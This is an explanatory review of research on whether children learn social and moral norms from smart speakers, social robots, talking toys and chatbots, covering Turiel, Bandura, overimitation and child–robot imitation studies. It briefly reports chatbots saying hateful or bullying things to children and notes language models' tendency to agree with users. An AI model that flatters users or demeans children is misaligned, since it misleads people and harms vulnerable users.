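# Children learning social and moral norms from AI conversational partners

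## Social norms, imitation and the machines children talk to

Children learn much of how to behave by watching and copying the people around them. Many now also talk to machines such as smart speakers, robots, talking toys and chatbots. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether children pick up social and moral rules from these conversational agents, a term for any machine that converses with people in speech or writing.

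A six-year-old shouts at the smart speaker in the kitchen to play her dinosaur song. She doesn't say "please", but the speaker answers cheerfully and plays it. Her grandmother would probably have made her ask again. What, if anything, has the girl learned about talking to people?

A child who gives a smart speaker orders without saying "please" may learn nothing from it. She may learn only that speakers work without "please", which is true and harmless, or her idea of how to ask anyone for anything may shift a little. Parents care which of these happens. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, a May 2025 survey of 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 or younger, found that more parents counted good manners among their biggest daily priorities than screen time.

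### Norms, conventions and morals

A social norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists some that apply to conversation, such as how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Children work out many norms that no one deliberately teaches them. A child who holds a norm follows it and also judges other people by it, which is how a norm differs from a habit. For example, a girl's habit of shouting at a smart speaker reflects a norm if she also tells her little brother off for saying "please" to it.

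*Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which ties norms to two kinds of expectation, about what other people do and about what they think one ought to do. When a smart speaker obeys a child's shout, its response shows her what works on a speaker, but it is poor evidence of how people behave or what they think is right. She can treat it as evidence about people only if she thinks of the machine as something like a person.

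Children also distinguish conventions from moral norms. Conventions, such as table manners and school dress, hold because a group or an authority has settled on them. Moral norms concern harm, fairness or rights, and children tend to think them valid whatever an authority says. The psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing this distinction in the 1970s, challenging the view of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg that young children see all rules alike, as orders from adults. Kohlberg thought that when children under about six call something wrong, they mean little more than that it brings punishment.

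Turiel's method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it, starts with a short story about a misdeed. The researcher then asks the child some questions:

- Is it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong in another school, or another country?
- Why is it wrong?

A child treats the rule against pushing someone off a swing as moral if she thinks pushing is wrong everywhere, even without a rule, because it hurts. She treats a rule against pyjamas at school as a convention if she thinks wearing them is wrong only while the school forbids it. *Social Domain Theory*, an online introduction to this research, reprints an interview with a four-year-old who had just seen a boy at her preschool hit another child too hard. Asked whether that would be all right if there were no rule about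 hitting, she said no, "because he could get hurt and start to cry."

Researchers ran many studies of this type between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, and the results strongly supported Turiel. By age four, and often earlier, most children distinguished hitting and stealing from chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name. Even *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), a paper critical of the division, describes the test in much the same way.

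Manners are hard to place in the scheme, even though saying "please" looks like a plain convention. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. They tended to judge this wrong even if the hosts allowed it, much as they judged hitting, and Nichols attributed this to disgust. Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked whether the act affected anyone badly. Seventy-one per cent said it affected the other guests, and those people were more likely to condemn it despite the hosts' permission.

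Bad manners can do harm, but Royzman and others later pointed out that this harm depends on a custom people could have settled differently. A girl who shouts at her grandmother hurts her because the two share a convention about asking nicely. Nobody in the kitchen is hurt when the girl shouts at a smart speaker. A child who sees this difference can stop saying "please" to the speaker and still value it just as much elsewhere.

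The two theories also lead to different expectations about machines, although neither Turiel nor Nichols was writing about them. Turiel held that a child can work out that hitting is wrong from the victim's pain, without being told or copying anyone, but has to learn from other people which greeting is polite. On his account, a machine should influence a child's conventions more than her moral norms. A child who thinks hitting is wrong even if her teacher allows it is unlikely to change her mind because a smart speaker allows it. In Nichols's theory, children learn both kinds of rule mainly from the people around them, and emotion then sets some of the rules apart. If he is right, a machine's example could influence children's moral norms more than Turiel's theory suggests.

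Researchers also disagree about whether Turiel's definition of morality holds outside Western countries. In two studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, people judged acts such as eating a pet dog that had been killed by a car. Many gave the "moral" pattern of answers about acts they called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open. The distinction is better supported as a description of how young children sort schoolyard offences than as a definition of morality, and the description is the relevant part for the girl and her speaker.

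### Five steps from the speaker to the grandmother

For a machine to change how a child treats people, five things have to happen, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The machine shows a behaviour. A robot says "thank you", or a chatbot gives its verdict on whether telling tales is fair.
2. The child notices the behaviour and copies it. Researchers can check this by comparing children who met the machine with children who did not.
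3. She takes it as a rule. She corrects others who break it, or her answers to questions like Turiel's show that she thinks people ought to do it.
4. She uses it with people. The name for this is transfer, and a good test involves a person who had no part in the session with the machine.
5. She keeps it. To find out, somebody has to come back weeks or months later.

The dinosaur song doesn't quite fit the start of this chain, because the speaker never shouted. The girl shouted without an example to copy, and the speaker rewarded it. Machines can teach by response as well as by example, so a researcher who looks only for imitation will miss some of what children learn from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2014 proposal by Colombo that people store norms as maps of what different surroundings reward. If so, the speaker's cheerful answer teaches the girl that shouting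 at it works. But she could learn one norm for the speaker and another for the grandmother, which would leave her manners towards people unchanged.

Copying a robot, learning a norm from it, applying that norm to people and retaining it are separate steps, and each needs its own evidence. Children may copy for fun or to please the adult running the session, and they even copy actions that clearly serve no purpose (overimitation). A child can hold a firm rule about robots and never think of applying it to her mother. She can also try a robot's funny greeting on her mother that evening and forget it within days.

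The losses also compound. If 70 per cent of children (an invented figure) got through each of the four steps after the machine had shown the behaviour, only about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would get through all four. An experiment can therefore find strong copying even if machines have little lasting effect on children's manners.

The caution applies to negative results too, because most of the direct evidence comes from short sessions, often a single one. If a child shows no change a month after twenty minutes with a robot, we can infer little about the effects of shouting at a smart speaker every morning for years.

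### The machines

The kitchen speaker in the example is a scripted assistant. Older versions of Alexa and Siri match each request to a prepared reply, so a rude request and a polite one get much the same answer. Some newer voice assistants run on language models and don't work this way.

A social robot has a body and interacts through speech, gaze and gesture. In laboratory studies, a hidden researcher often controls what the robot says and does while the child believes it acts by itself. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" setup. It lets the experimenter control what the child sees, but it also means the robot responds with human timing and can follow a child's rambling sentences, which a robot from a shop may not be able to do. These studies therefore give good evidence of how children treat something they believe is a machine, but weaker evidence of what happens when they use a real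 product.

Talking toys used to play recordings. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026) (roughly, "AI is raising your child for you"), describes a newer kind of plush toy that calls a child of four or five by name, remembers yesterday's conversation and asks whether kindergarten was fun today. Companies sell such toys to parents as screen-free education but design them mainly as companions.

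A chatbot runs on a large language model and composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots. An AI companion, such as those on Character.AI, is a chatbot that its maker presents as a friend, partner or character. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed children for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Their report, *Talking to machines*, sorts products into "assistants" and "companions" by their marketing, but warns that the line is blurring as both kinds gain memory and a more personal manner. Half of the surveyed children who had used a general-purpose chatbot had used one for something personal or social.

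For a child who is learning how to behave, these machines differ in several ways that matter.

The range of a machine's replies determines what a child can copy from it. An experimenter can list everything a scripted robot will do, but nobody can do that for a chatbot, and some of what chatbots produce is a bad example. Among the Australian children who had used one, 9 per cent said it had shared or said hateful things about a group of people, and 6 per cent said it had been offensive, mean or bullying towards them.

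Memory lets a child's exchanges with a machine build from one day to the next, as friendships do. If a smart speaker stores nothing from previous days, a child can be rude to it on Monday without consequences on Tuesday. Voice matters because much of politeness is tone, and because a five-year-old may not be able to read. A machine with a body can also show behaviour that a text window cannot, such as waiting its turn or looking at the person who is speaking.

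Among people, disapproval helps keep norms in place. A grandmother might frown, or refuse to fetch a biscuit until the child says "please". A scripted assistant objects only if a designer has written the objection. A chatbot can object to almost anything, though language models are known to tend to agree with the user. A machine that never objects to how a child speaks to it doesn't give her the correction she would get from a person, even if it sets no bad example itself.

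### Who talks to them, and at what age

Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They found that 78 per cent had used a general-purpose chatbot and 8 per cent an AI companion, while 16 per cent used one or the other at least daily. The survey left out Alexa and Siri. It recruited from an online panel that families had chosen to join, with quotas to match the population, so the figures are good estimates but not exact.

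Chatbot use is harder to measure among younger children. The best recent figure comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 36 per cent of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Data on children under nine come mainly from parents' answers, which Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* breaks down by age.

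| Age | Country | Who answered | Voice assistant | General-purpose chatbot | AI companion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | US, 2025 | Parents | 27% | – | – | Pew Research Center |
| 5–7 | US, 2025 | Parents | 36% | 3% | – | Pew Research Center |
| 8–10 | US, 2025 | Parents | 46% | 7% | – | Pew Research Center |
| 9 | US, 2026 | Children | – | 36% (either kind) | 36% (either kind) | Youth AI Safety Institute |
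| 10–12 | Australia, 2026 | Children | – | 64% | 6% | Herbert and colleagues |
| 13–15 | Australia, 2026 | Children | – | 86% | 10% | Herbert and colleagues |
| 16–17 | Australia, 2026 | Children | – | 89% | 9% | Herbert and colleagues |

Parents' ignorance of their children's chatbot use probably explains only a small part of the jump from 7 per cent to 36 per cent around the age of nine. In Australia, 85 per cent of parents whose child had used a general-purpose chatbot knew about it. Some of the gap may reflect timing, since the two publications are more than a year apart and use was growing fast. The voice-assistant column covers a broad range of use, because Pew Research Center told parents to count a child who only listens to music.

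A third of the Australian users had asked a chatbot what to do in a situation, which is close to asking it for a norm. Older teenagers did this more than the youngest group (38 against 29 per cent). Children aged 10 to 12 were more likely than teenagers to hang out with a chatbot or chat about their interests (21 against 15 per cent). Huxiu reports a similar pattern in a 2025 survey of 8,563 Chinese pupils, in which primary-school children were the age group most likely to chat with AI or confide in it.

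Only a minority of children so far use AI as a conversational partner. EU Kids Online (2026) found that children aged 9 and 10 in 17 European countries use generative AI for very few activities. In Britain, Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of AI users aged 8 to 17 have treated it as someone to talk to, or "as a friend". Children may also not categorise AI tools as the surveys do. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that many children in the regulator's research did not seem to tell one AI tool from another.

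Almost nobody has watched younger children talk to chatbots at home. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues used data from a parental monitoring app to analyse what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. Only 98 were under ten according to the birth dates their parents had entered, and in some of those cases a parent had probably mistyped the date or an older sibling also used the tablet. The data included the children's messages but not the chatbots' replies.

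## How children turn actions they see into rules

Almost everything psychologists know about how young children learn rules by watching comes from experiments in which the child watches a person. Studies of robots mostly reuse these set-ups, with a robot as the demonstrator. The human experiments also show that it is hard for an observer to tell whether a child who copies an action has taken it as a rule.

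### Bandura's inflatable clown

In the 1950s many psychologists were behaviourists, who thought that people learn a behaviour by trying it and being rewarded or punished. Albert Bandura suspected that children could learn just by watching others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bandura and Bobo* describes how his experiments with an inflatable clown challenged the behaviourist view.

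*Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) reports an experiment with 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. Each child in the experimental groups sat in one corner of a room making pictures with potato prints and stickers, while an adult sat in the opposite corner with a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable clown, the Bobo doll. For 24 of the children, the adult quietly built things and ignored the clown. For another 24, the adult built for about a minute, then sat on the clown and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, making remarks such as "Sock him in the nose". The remaining 24 children saw no adult.

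The scene lasted ten minutes, and nobody told the child to watch it. The experimenter then let every child play with very attractive toys but, after about two minutes, said she was keeping the toys for other children, which was meant to annoy the child slightly. Finally, the child spent 20 minutes in a different room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, and peaceful toys such as crayons and a tea set. An observer behind a one-way mirror scored what the child did in each five-second interval.

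Of the 24 children who had watched the attack, 22 copied some of the adult's unusual moves. On the measure of copied physical aggression, boys averaged 25.8 if they had watched a man and 12.4 if they had watched a woman, while girls averaged 7.2 and 5.5 respectively. Among children who had seen no adult, boys averaged 2.0 and girls 1.2. About a third of the children who saw the attack also repeated the adult's harmless comments, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no other child said.

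In the 1961 data, children who saw an adult attack the Bobo doll stood out from children who had seen no adult mainly for repeating the adult's acts and phrases. The groups did not differ reliably in gun play, or in plain punching of the doll, which children do without any example. The Association for Psychological Science, however, describes the children as inventing new ways to hurt Bobo, such as aiming a toy gun at him. Children who had watched a man play quietly were less aggressive on several measures than children who had watched nobody.

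Bandura later replaced the live adult with a filmed one and with a cartoon character. In a 1973 summary, which the course provider Alison reproduces, he called the cartoon a "somewhat weaker teacher" than the live or filmed adult, though it loosened children's restraint on aggression just as much. So a figure can influence a child's behaviour without being in the room or being a person. In some of the films the adult was given sweets for the attack, in some the adult was punished, and in others neither happened. According to Macmillan's *The Classic Bobo Doll Experiment*, children copied much more when the adult got sweets or nothing happened than when the adult was punished. An action that nobody objects to can apparently teach children about as well as one that is rewarded.

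Critics have raised several problems with these studies:

- Hitting a toy that bounces back up may not count as aggression. The narrator of a film about the experiment, Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, replies that researchers test bombardiers on simulated targets too. That is a fair defence of the doll as a test of what children have learned, but it doesn't tell us whether they would hit a playmate.
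- The doll was new to many children. Academy 4SC's *The Bobo Doll Experiment* reports a later finding that children who didn't know the toy were five times as likely to copy the attack as children who did.
- The experimenter annoyed the children before testing them, a step at which Gizmodo says critics have aimed much of their fire. It can't explain the differences between the groups, since all of them went through it, but it does mean that the results describe slightly cross children.
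- The children saw one ten-minute scene, and nobody checked for lasting effects. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that researchers are still interested in whether the behaviour carries over to other situations.

Bandura's results are also limited as evidence about norms, because he measured what the children did but never asked them whether the Bobo doll ought to be hit, or whether a child who left it alone was doing something wrong.

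### The puzzle box

A child who copies a useful action may simply have learned how to get something she wants. Researchers began adding useless steps to their demonstrations to find out whether children copy for other reasons.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, built a plastic box with a bolt covering a hole in the top and a small door covering a hole in the front. The reward lay in a tube behind the door. The demonstrator removed the bolt and poked a stick into the top hole, where it only hit a barrier, then opened the door and used the stick to fetch the reward. Observers could see the barrier in a transparent version of the box, but in an opaque version they could not tell that the poking at the top was useless.

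Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda behaved differently with the opaque and clear boxes. Among those that started with the opaque box, the median animal put 59 per cent of its pokes into the useless top hole, but only 6 per cent after moving on to the clear box. Seeing the barrier made no difference to the 16 Scottish nursery children, aged three and four. Those who started with the opaque box put 71 per cent of their pokes into the top hole, and then 80 per cent with the clear box. Those who started with the clear box put 75 per cent of their pokes there.

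The children kept copying when the experimenter was out of the room, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please her. In a pilot study, some children had told her that they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment she therefore left before each attempt, after telling the child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker and that she wouldn't be able to see. Children in the pilot had copied even when the demonstrator was a glove puppet.

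Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this habit "overimitation" and tried hard to stop it. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless actions. For example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, and he warmly praised the child for saying that the feather was "silly". He then used both useful and useless steps to open a new, largely transparent puzzle object, and left the child alone to get a toy turtle out of it.

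Training children to spot silly actions didn't stop them from copying the useless step. For the three objects, the odds that they performed it were 147, 22 and 5 times the odds for children who had never seen the demonstration. The children who had been best at spotting silly actions copied just as much as the rest.

Lyons and colleagues then told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. The experimenter pretended to be in a rush and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying stayed about as common with two of the objects. It fell with the third, but the same actions were still four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to, but copying did not reliably drop.

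Even when the children copied a useless step, they could adapt it to make it more efficient. One such step was turning a wire basket by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing the adult use that handle, 78 per cent found an easier grip.

### Why copy a step that does nothing?

Psychologists have offered four main explanations, only one of which involves a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) compare several of them.

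| Explanation | What the child is thinking | When she is alone | When someone else skips the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | "The box won't open without it" | She still copies | She expects the box to stay shut |
| Wish to affiliate | "I want to be like you, and do this with you" | She should copy less | She has little reason to mind |
| Assumed rule | "This is how one does it" | She still copies | She objects, even if the box opens |
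| Copy now, refine later | "It may matter, so I'll keep it for now" | She copies at first, then drops it | She may learn that the step is useless |

Lyons and colleagues argue that children copy useless steps because they automatically, and in these cases mistakenly, treat whatever an adult does on purpose to an unfamiliar object as necessary to make it work. This assumption is usually right for everyday objects such as light switches and zips, and it explains why praise, haste and direct warnings made so little difference to children's copying. Studies of tools also offer some support. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment by Frick and colleagues, in which children copied a useless step less often if the adult used a different tool for it. Using one tool for everything may make it harder to see which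 action produced the result.

But the warning experiment doesn't show whether children believe an action is physically needed to open the box or assume it is a rule, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in both of Lyons's toughest tests. A child who has learned that one opens this box by first pulling out the red bolt may sincerely believe that she "has to" pull it out, just as she has to wash her hands before lunch. She would also do it with nobody watching.

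Children overimitate more as they get older. Preschoolers copy more useless steps than two-year-olds, and adults copy even more faithfully, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. If children overimitated because they misunderstood how objects work, as the causal explanation holds, they should do it less as they learn more. Few adults can believe that poking a stick against a visible barrier releases a prize from somewhere else.

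The wish to affiliate fits the change with age better. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* describes a proposal by Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter that children copy both to learn what works and to show that they are like the people around them. However, *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports overimitation, the copying of useless steps, in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social contact with the demonstrator. A wish to affiliate can explain this result only if people want to be like others even when nobody will notice.

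Children in Horner and Whiten's study did not appear to copy first and refine later. They had three turns with each box and showed no sign of dropping the useless step by the second box. However, they saw a new demonstration before every turn, which may have kept them copying the step.

No single explanation covers all of this, and a child could have two of these reasons at once. Only the assumed rule predicts that the child will complain when somebody else leaves the step out, so researchers look for complaints to find out whether children have learned a norm.

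### One odd action and a puppet who does it differently

Three-year-olds will correct a puppet that breaks the rules of a game an adult has taught them. But in those studies, the adult had said something like "This is how it's done", which suggests that there is a rule. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) studied how children interpret an action that nobody has presented as a rule.

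They were also testing Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of "natural pedagogy", which holds that humans are born sensitive to signals of teaching, such as eye contact and a greeting. On this theory, children take the signals to mean that what comes next is worth learning and applies generally. If children need such signals to infer a rule, they should infer fewer rules from an adult who isn't paying them any attention.

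In the first experiment, 48 German three-year-olds first played with an adult and a polar-bear puppet, Max. The puppet made simple mistakes, such as trying to put a disk on a peg the wrong way round, so that the children got used to correcting it. While Max then slept, an adult rummaged in her bag, pulled out two objects with a surprised laugh and did something arbitrary with them. In one task, she held a piece of wood flat and used its end to push another object forward.

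Each child saw the action done in one of three ways. For a third of the children, an adult looked at them, said "Look!" and acted on purpose. For another third, a stranger at a separate table did the same thing on purpose without paying attention to the child. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident, with an "Oops!" The child then had a turn with the objects. Max woke up, asked for them and got the same result in a different way, for example by laying the wood on top of the object and pushing from there. Each child did four such tasks.

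The second experiment, with 48 new children, removed the remaining hints that the objects had a proper use. The adults had found junk on the child's chair and put it in a rubbish bag. Later the demonstrator took out items such as a damaged snail shell, a piece of bark or a crumpled sandwich wrapper, looked at them quizzically and improvised actions with them.

Schmidt and colleagues counted four kinds of response as protest:

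- objections in the language of rules, such as "You should not do it this way!"
- instructions that referred to the adult's action, such as "Not like this!"
- showing Max the adult's way, for example with the words "Like this!"
- telling on him to the adult, as in "He does it differently!"

A bare "No!" didn't count, and neither did an order to do something the adult had never done. A child could score one point per task, so the averages below are out of four.

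| How the adult acted | Experiment 1 (objects from her bag) | Experiment 2 (junk from a rubbish bag) |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, showing the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| On purpose, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

After seeing a deliberate action, children protested in about a third of the tasks in the first experiment and a fifth in the second, compared with under a tenth after seeing an accident. This difference was statistically reliable in both experiments (p = .022 and p = .025). Protest rates did not differ reliably between children who were shown the action and children who were ignored, but with 16 children in each group, a moderate effect of teaching could have gone undetected.

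Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" because the children saw a stranger do something once, for no reason, and then objected when somebody else did it differently. The researchers don't think children do this with everything they see. The actions in the experiment had no practical purpose, so doing them in a certain way looked like the point. A child who sees her father reach for a cup with his left hand probably doesn't conclude that everyone must use the left hand.

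### Is telling off a puppet good evidence?

*Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) compares protest with other ways of finding out whether a child holds a norm. Watching what the child does is not enough, because a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward has obeyed the rules of chess but may only be pushing a toy. Interviews like Turiel's require a child who can talk fairly well, and they tend to test her knowledge of rules that everyone around her already shares. Looking times, which researchers use with babies, show what a child expects to happen, but she may expect something without thinking that it ought to happen. Protest is better evidence because a child who corrects someone else, with nothing to gain from it, is applying a standard to another person.

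This result calls for caution because two of the four kinds of protest may not be about what someone ought to do. A child who says "He does it differently!" may only be expressing surprise. The accident condition partly addresses this concern, since those children had seen the same movement and rarely remarked on the change. But they may not have expected an accident to happen again, in which case a different movement wouldn't have surprised them. It would help to know how many children used words such as "must" and "wrong", but the combined scores don't show this.

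The warm-up had taught the children that Max gets things wrong, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that if the children had only been helping a clumsy puppet, they would have corrected him equally in all three conditions. Max had also slept through the demonstration and never said he was trying to copy it.

Silence is harder to interpret than protest because a child who says nothing may see no rule, may be shy, or may not care what the puppet does. The researchers excluded three children in each experiment who never helped or corrected the puppet during the warm-up, and they still describe the protest rates as rather low. The method can therefore show that some three-year-olds infer a norm from a single action, but it is a poor measure of how many do. Likewise, in any experiment where a robot sets the example, children who don't protest afterwards may still have learned a rule from the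 robot.

A puppet is also safe to correct. A three-year-old who corrects Max might not dare to correct her teacher, and the method partly measures her willingness to speak up.

### Whom children copy

If children inferred rules from everyone they saw, they would learn some strange ones. *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms* (Oláh and Király, 2019) tested one possible filter, which is whether the person they are watching follows social norms. Forty-five three-year-olds watched short videos of two women. One cut paper with scissors and ate with a fork. The other cut up a banana with the scissors and combed her hair with the fork, and did both confidently and successfully. Each woman then built a small tower of blocks. One used a single double block for the middle section, and the other used two separate blocks. The children then had their own turn with the blocks.

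Twelve children built the tower in their own way. Of the other 33, 26 copied the woman who had used her fork and scissors normally, and 7 copied the woman who had combed her hair with a fork. Neither way of building was better, so the children apparently chose whom to copy based on how each woman had used familiar objects.

In half of the sessions, both women looked into the camera, waved and said "Hi" before building, which are teaching signals in the theory of natural pedagogy. The greeting made no difference, as 13 children copied the conventional woman in the sessions with it and 13 in the sessions without it. Together with Schmidt's results, this suggests that by the age of three, children don't need an adult to signal that she is teaching. Oláh and Király think that the signals may matter more to babies, who have little other knowledge by which to judge a teacher. They also suggest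 that three-year-olds may take an experimenter's request to watch a video as a sign that there is something to learn.

The study doesn't show whether a child would refuse to copy the odd woman if there were nobody else to copy, or what the children thought of her. Oláh and Király favour the idea that the children saw her as someone who didn't share their culture, but admit that she may have seemed ignorant or just funny to them.

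Other studies that Oláh and Király review show similar selectivity much earlier. At 14 months, infants copy people who speak the family's language more than people who speak a foreign one, and copy new actions from adults more than from other children. During their third year, children become more likely to reproduce redundant actions than to leave them out. Three-year-olds therefore copy more faithfully than they did at two, but they are also selective about whom they copy, so it is an open question whether they would copy a machine.

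### Manners are easier to copy than morals

Every action in the puzzle-box, puppet and tower studies was harmless. It makes sense for children to copy harmless conventions before they know the reasons for them, because waiting for a reason for each one would take a long time.

Imitation probably teaches conventions more readily than moral norms. Turiel held that the victim's pain is enough to show a child that hitting is wrong, and adults tend to explain moral rules by pointing to the other child's feelings. If Turiel is right, seeing somebody hit conflicts with what a child learns from both of these sources, but nothing comparable tells the child that it is wrong to push a snail shell with a stick.

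Bandura's experiments challenge the idea that example matters less for moral norms than for conventional ones. An adult's example led nursery-school children to punch, kick and shout, which their teachers tell them not to do, and even a cartoon could weaken their restraint. Schmidt and Rakoczy find that children of two or three rapidly learn and enforce both kinds of norm, which doesn't suggest that example matters less for moral ones. Many moral questions also arise when no one is visibly upset, such as how two friends should divide sweets if one did more of the work and the other is hungrier, or whether it is disloyal to tell the teacher what your brother did. On these questions, a child may depend on other people's example nearly as much as she does for table manners.

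The Bobo studies support this objection less than they seem to, because the children hit a plastic clown, which couldn't suffer, and we don't know whether their opinion of hitting changed. A child can kick something because it looks like fun and still think that kicking people is wrong. Bandura showed that an example can change how children act, including in ways that adults disapprove of. Other studies, which used bits of wood and sandwich wrappers, provide the evidence that a single example can give a child a new rule that she then holds other people to.

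## Whether children copy and trust machines as they do people

Children copy pointless actions from both robots and people. It is less clear whether they copy robots as much as people, because two experiments published in 2020 had different results. Children can also trust a machine by believing what it tells them, which psychologists study with other methods.

### Two experiments with puzzle boxes

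Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020), in *Preschoolers’ Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, tested 107 children aged five and six in Germany. Each child got a transparent box of golden marbles, which they could exchange for stickers. The box had a lever on top and a button on the side, but neither clearly had any effect on the marbles. To get a marble out, a child only had to open a flap and put in a magnetic rod.

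Twenty-nine children watched videos of a woman using the box, and 34 watched videos of Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Each child saw three videos, all under a minute long, and had a turn after each one. In every video, the woman or the robot greeted the child, asked whether the child was watching and took out a marble. In the first video, the demonstrator moved the lever and pushed the button before opening the flap. In the second, the demonstrator went straight to the flap, and in the third went back to the lever and button. The experimenter told the children to get the marble however they liked, and left the room during their turns. Another 44 children had a single turn without seeing a video, so that the researchers could see how often children play with the lever and button anyway.

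The table gives the share of children who used the lever, the button or both.

| Who demonstrated | After the long method | After the short method | After the long method again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman (29 children) | 83% | 34% | 79% |
| A robot (34 children) | 91% | 44% | 91% |
| Nobody (44 children, one turn) | 27% | – | – |

The difference between the woman and the robot was not statistically significant (p = .27). On the first turn, 62 per cent of the children in each group performed both useless actions.

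By the third turn, the children had seen the short method and had a chance to use it, so few can have believed that the lever was necessary. Some even took the marble out, put it back, and went through the whole routine. This is hard to explain if, as Lyons and colleagues argue, children copy useless steps because they misunderstand how the box works. Schleihauf and colleagues think the children had a social reason, such as wanting to be like the demonstrator or assuming that this was how it should be done. They think a robot can prompt such a reason too.

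The result is weaker evidence that children copy the robot and the woman equally. Each group had about 30 children, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Most children who watched the robot did both useless actions, so the rate could not have been much higher among those who watched the woman.

A human adult was also present in the robot group. The experimenter had played a game with each child, told the child to watch the video carefully and announced whose turn it was. Some children may have copied the robot because they thought she wanted them to, although she turned her back during the videos. Similarly, at home a parent has usually chosen the talking toy and switched it on.

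Sommer, Davidson and colleagues (2020), in *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans*, found that children copied a robot's useless actions, but less than they copied a person's, whether the actions looked functional or ritual. AllPsych's *Children Will Imitate Robots* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Children aged four to six watched a person or a robot open a box with a wooden stick, adding unnecessary actions such as tapping the top three times. The box held a toy for some children and was empty for others, which left the procedure with no obvious purpose. AllPsych reports a difference between robot and person only for some of the ritual actions with the empty box. The researchers report one for both kinds of action, and their own account is more reliable.

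### Why the two results might differ

Schleihauf and colleagues showed children both the woman and the robot on a laptop, which may have hidden a difference in their influence, because the woman might have more influence in person. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight several chances to copy useless actions, and the older ones copied a live demonstrator more than a filmed one. But Schleihauf and colleagues cite experiments in which five-year-olds copied live and filmed demonstrators equally, and 83 per cent of the children in their own study copied the filmed woman.

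Researchers have also compared Nao with an adult in simpler imitation games. In *Child-robot interactions in different body and emotions oriented tasks*, children aged three to six imitated the robot's movements about as well as the adult's. In *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, where the child sat facing the demonstrator, the difference between robot and human depended on the child's age. These games mainly measure how well children can copy, so they are weaker evidence of whether a child will choose to copy a useless action.

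I would worry more about how the woman in Schleihauf's videos moved.

The robot pushed the lever with the side of its hand, palms facing up, and the woman did the same so that the videos would match. Her movements therefore looked oddly mechanical, and some children may have copied her less than they would copy an ordinary adult. Schleihauf's team suggest adding a group that sees a person move naturally.

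To explain the gap they found, Sommer's team suggest that children copy first and refine later, but copy more faithfully when they can engage with the demonstrator. Schleihauf's robot may have been engaging enough to close the gap. It spoke to the children in their own language, lights in its eyes changed colour to suggest eye contact, and some children waved back at it. An earlier puppet experiment, which Schleihauf's team cite, fits this explanation less well. Children copied the puppet less than they copied a person, but they could see a human moving it.

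Friendly signals from human demonstrators do not always increase copying. The older children in Marsh's study copied more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, and a greeting made no difference to the three-year-olds in Oláh and Király's tower study. Pauen's *Investigating the impact of social and biological cues in children's perception of humanoid robots* sets out a more direct test, in which one group of children sees a robot without the greeting, eyes and friendly voice, and another sees a robot that moves less like a living thing.

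The purpose of the task probably doesn't explain the difference. Schleihauf's demonstrations always ended with a marble, so children could have thought the useless steps were practical. But Sommer's team found their gap with functional actions too.

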